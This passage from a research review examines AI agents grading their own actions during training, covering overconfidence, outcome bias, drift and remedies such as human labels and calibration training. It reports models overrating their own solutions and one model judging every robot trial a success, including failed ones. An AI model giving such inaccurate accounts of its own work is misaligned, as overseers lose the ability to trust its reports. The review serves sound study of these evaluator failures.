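| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates of success after the attempt barely distinguished good work from bad. Estimates made before the attempt, from the task description and the existing code, separated successes from failures slightly better. The differences aren't statistically significant, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model first gave a 45 percent chance of success because the task needed an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy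 solution, it raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the solution failed.

Every combination of actor and evaluator was overconfident, so self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

This was a hard test for the reviewers, because they could read the agent's code but couldn't run it or see the record of how the agent had produced it. A MISE evaluator is given the game's response to every action, which should make some mistakes easier to spot. But direct feedback doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot, and DeepSeek V3.1 judged every trial a success, including those it had failed.

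A more capable model is also not necessarily better at estimating its own limits. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success. Most were better than chance at distinguishing likely successes from likely failures, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

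### Knowing how the attempt ended

Telling the evaluator the outcome can cause outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by the information the agent had at the time.

Suppose an agent chooses between a tool that works 80 percent of the time and one that works 60 percent of the time. An evaluator that grades the choice +1 when the attempt succeeds and −1 when it fails gives the better tool an average grade of 0.6 and the worse one 0.2. The ranking is right, so over many attempts the agent would still learn to use the better tool, but it could have learned this from the environment reward. Outcome bias mainly removes the extra information that step-by-step grades should provide, because the evaluator gives a bad grade to every step of a failed attempt, including the sensible ones.

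The damage is greater if the evaluator treats one unlucky result as a general lesson. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with two tools, each with a record of at least 180 runs. A model read about a run in which the better tool failed by chance and wrote a lesson for future runs. In a fresh session, the same model saw the full records, the latest result and the lesson, then picked a tool for the next run.

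The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when given the lesson, compared with 0.4 percent when given an irrelevant note instead. Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was much smaller when the records stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault, so not every switch was a clear error.

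The instructions for writing the lesson may have contributed. After a failure, they told the model to work out why it had failed, which assumes something was wrong with the attempt. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of worse choices to 7.5 percent. Using the same instructions for successes and failures, with an explicit option to change nothing, lowered it to 3.1 percent. Nakayashiki didn't test whether these changes would also stop a model from learning when a tool really had broken.

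This experiment concerns stored lessons, like those in *RetroAgent*, rather than grades for individual steps. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using judges that could inspect the results of an agent's work themselves. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data, and two judges confirmed that all 200 had arrived. One judge had also received a false note that the attempt had failed, and it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70. An evaluator that trusts the stated outcome this much will repeat the environment's mistakes, such as when a strict program rejects a valid solution.

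Giving evaluators more information can still be worthwhile despite these risks. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that extra material, such as scoring criteria, improves judges' overall accuracy even though it introduces new biases.

### When judging is easier than doing

The case for self-evaluation depends on the model judging better than it acts. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that checking a solution is typically easier than producing one, but the advantage varies by task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites experiments that found no gap when Qwen-2 answered factual questions, and others in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models checked answers without a reference about as accurately as they solved the problems. The smaller models were worse at checking,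 which matters because the agents in MISE, RePro and *RetroAgent* are all small.

Learning to judge can also improve the actor. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to check their own solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B then solved 65.6 percent of the problems in one test set, 6 points more than after ordinary training to solve problems. This supports the suspicion that part of MISE's improvement came through the shared weights rather than the grades.

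Hindsight also helps the evaluator when the environment's reply exposes a mistake, as it did when the agent tried to open doors that were already open. It does not help with the inventory check, because the game replies with a list of what the player is carrying, which looks useful, and nothing in the record contradicts the belief that checking was a good idea. Hindsight should therefore correct only the mistakes that the environment exposes. Yeo and colleagues' HINT-SD results fit this pattern, since their small model was much better at locating failed function calls than errors in reasoning.

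### What the remedies cost

The most direct safeguard is to have people label a sample of actions and compare their labels with the model's grades. A set as large as Yao and colleagues' would contain about 65 inventory checks, enough to measure an approval rate of 81 percent to within about 5 points. Estimates for rare commands would be much less precise. The sample also goes out of date as the agent changes, so people would have to label new attempts throughout training. A near tripling in a command's share of actions is also a warning sign worth investigating, and spotting it takes less work because it requires no labels.

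Labels can also replace the faulty grades during some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker every tenth step was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one every second step. If each of MISE's three passes over 222 games produces one 19-action attempt per game, training involves about 12,700 actions. Labelling a tenth of them would take about 1,270 labels, less than twice as many as Yao and colleagues made, but labelling half would take more than 6,000. People would also have to supply the labels during training. A task score is an automatic substitute, but it applies to the whole attempt rather than to individual steps.

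A frozen copy of the original model would prevent drift but not shared mistakes. It would go on overrating the inventory check.

A different model might have different blind spots, but it may also share some of the actor's. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before the coding attempts, all three agreed on 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Instructing the reviewers to look for bugs reduced agreement to 44 percent of tasks and raised the share of agreed predictions that were correct to 38 percent. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount whether the work had succeeded or failed. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more on failed work, although the differences could be due to chance.

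Training the evaluator against real outcomes has given better results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used a proper scoring rule to reward an agent for stating accurate chances of success at each step. Before training, the agent's confidence was hardly any higher in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed. After training on recorded attempts, it ranked a success above a failure with a probability between 0.68 and 0.85 across three environments. In live training on ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not fall. The method needs an outcome for every attempt. It also trains the agent to predict the final result, not to identify which step helped, so an agent could predict its failures well and still overrate a step such as the inventory check.

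Giving the self-grades less weight limits the harm from any mistake. At a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the inventory check's advantage over the average action would fall from 0.21 to 0.02. But the agent would also learn less from correct praise, because the advantage of correctly praised actions would shrink by the same factor. A low weight also gives little protection under GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, because the algorithm rescales the rewards. Self-Guide withdraws the grades late in training, which avoids choosing one weight for the whole run, but the agent must then unlearn any bad habits using only the environment reward.
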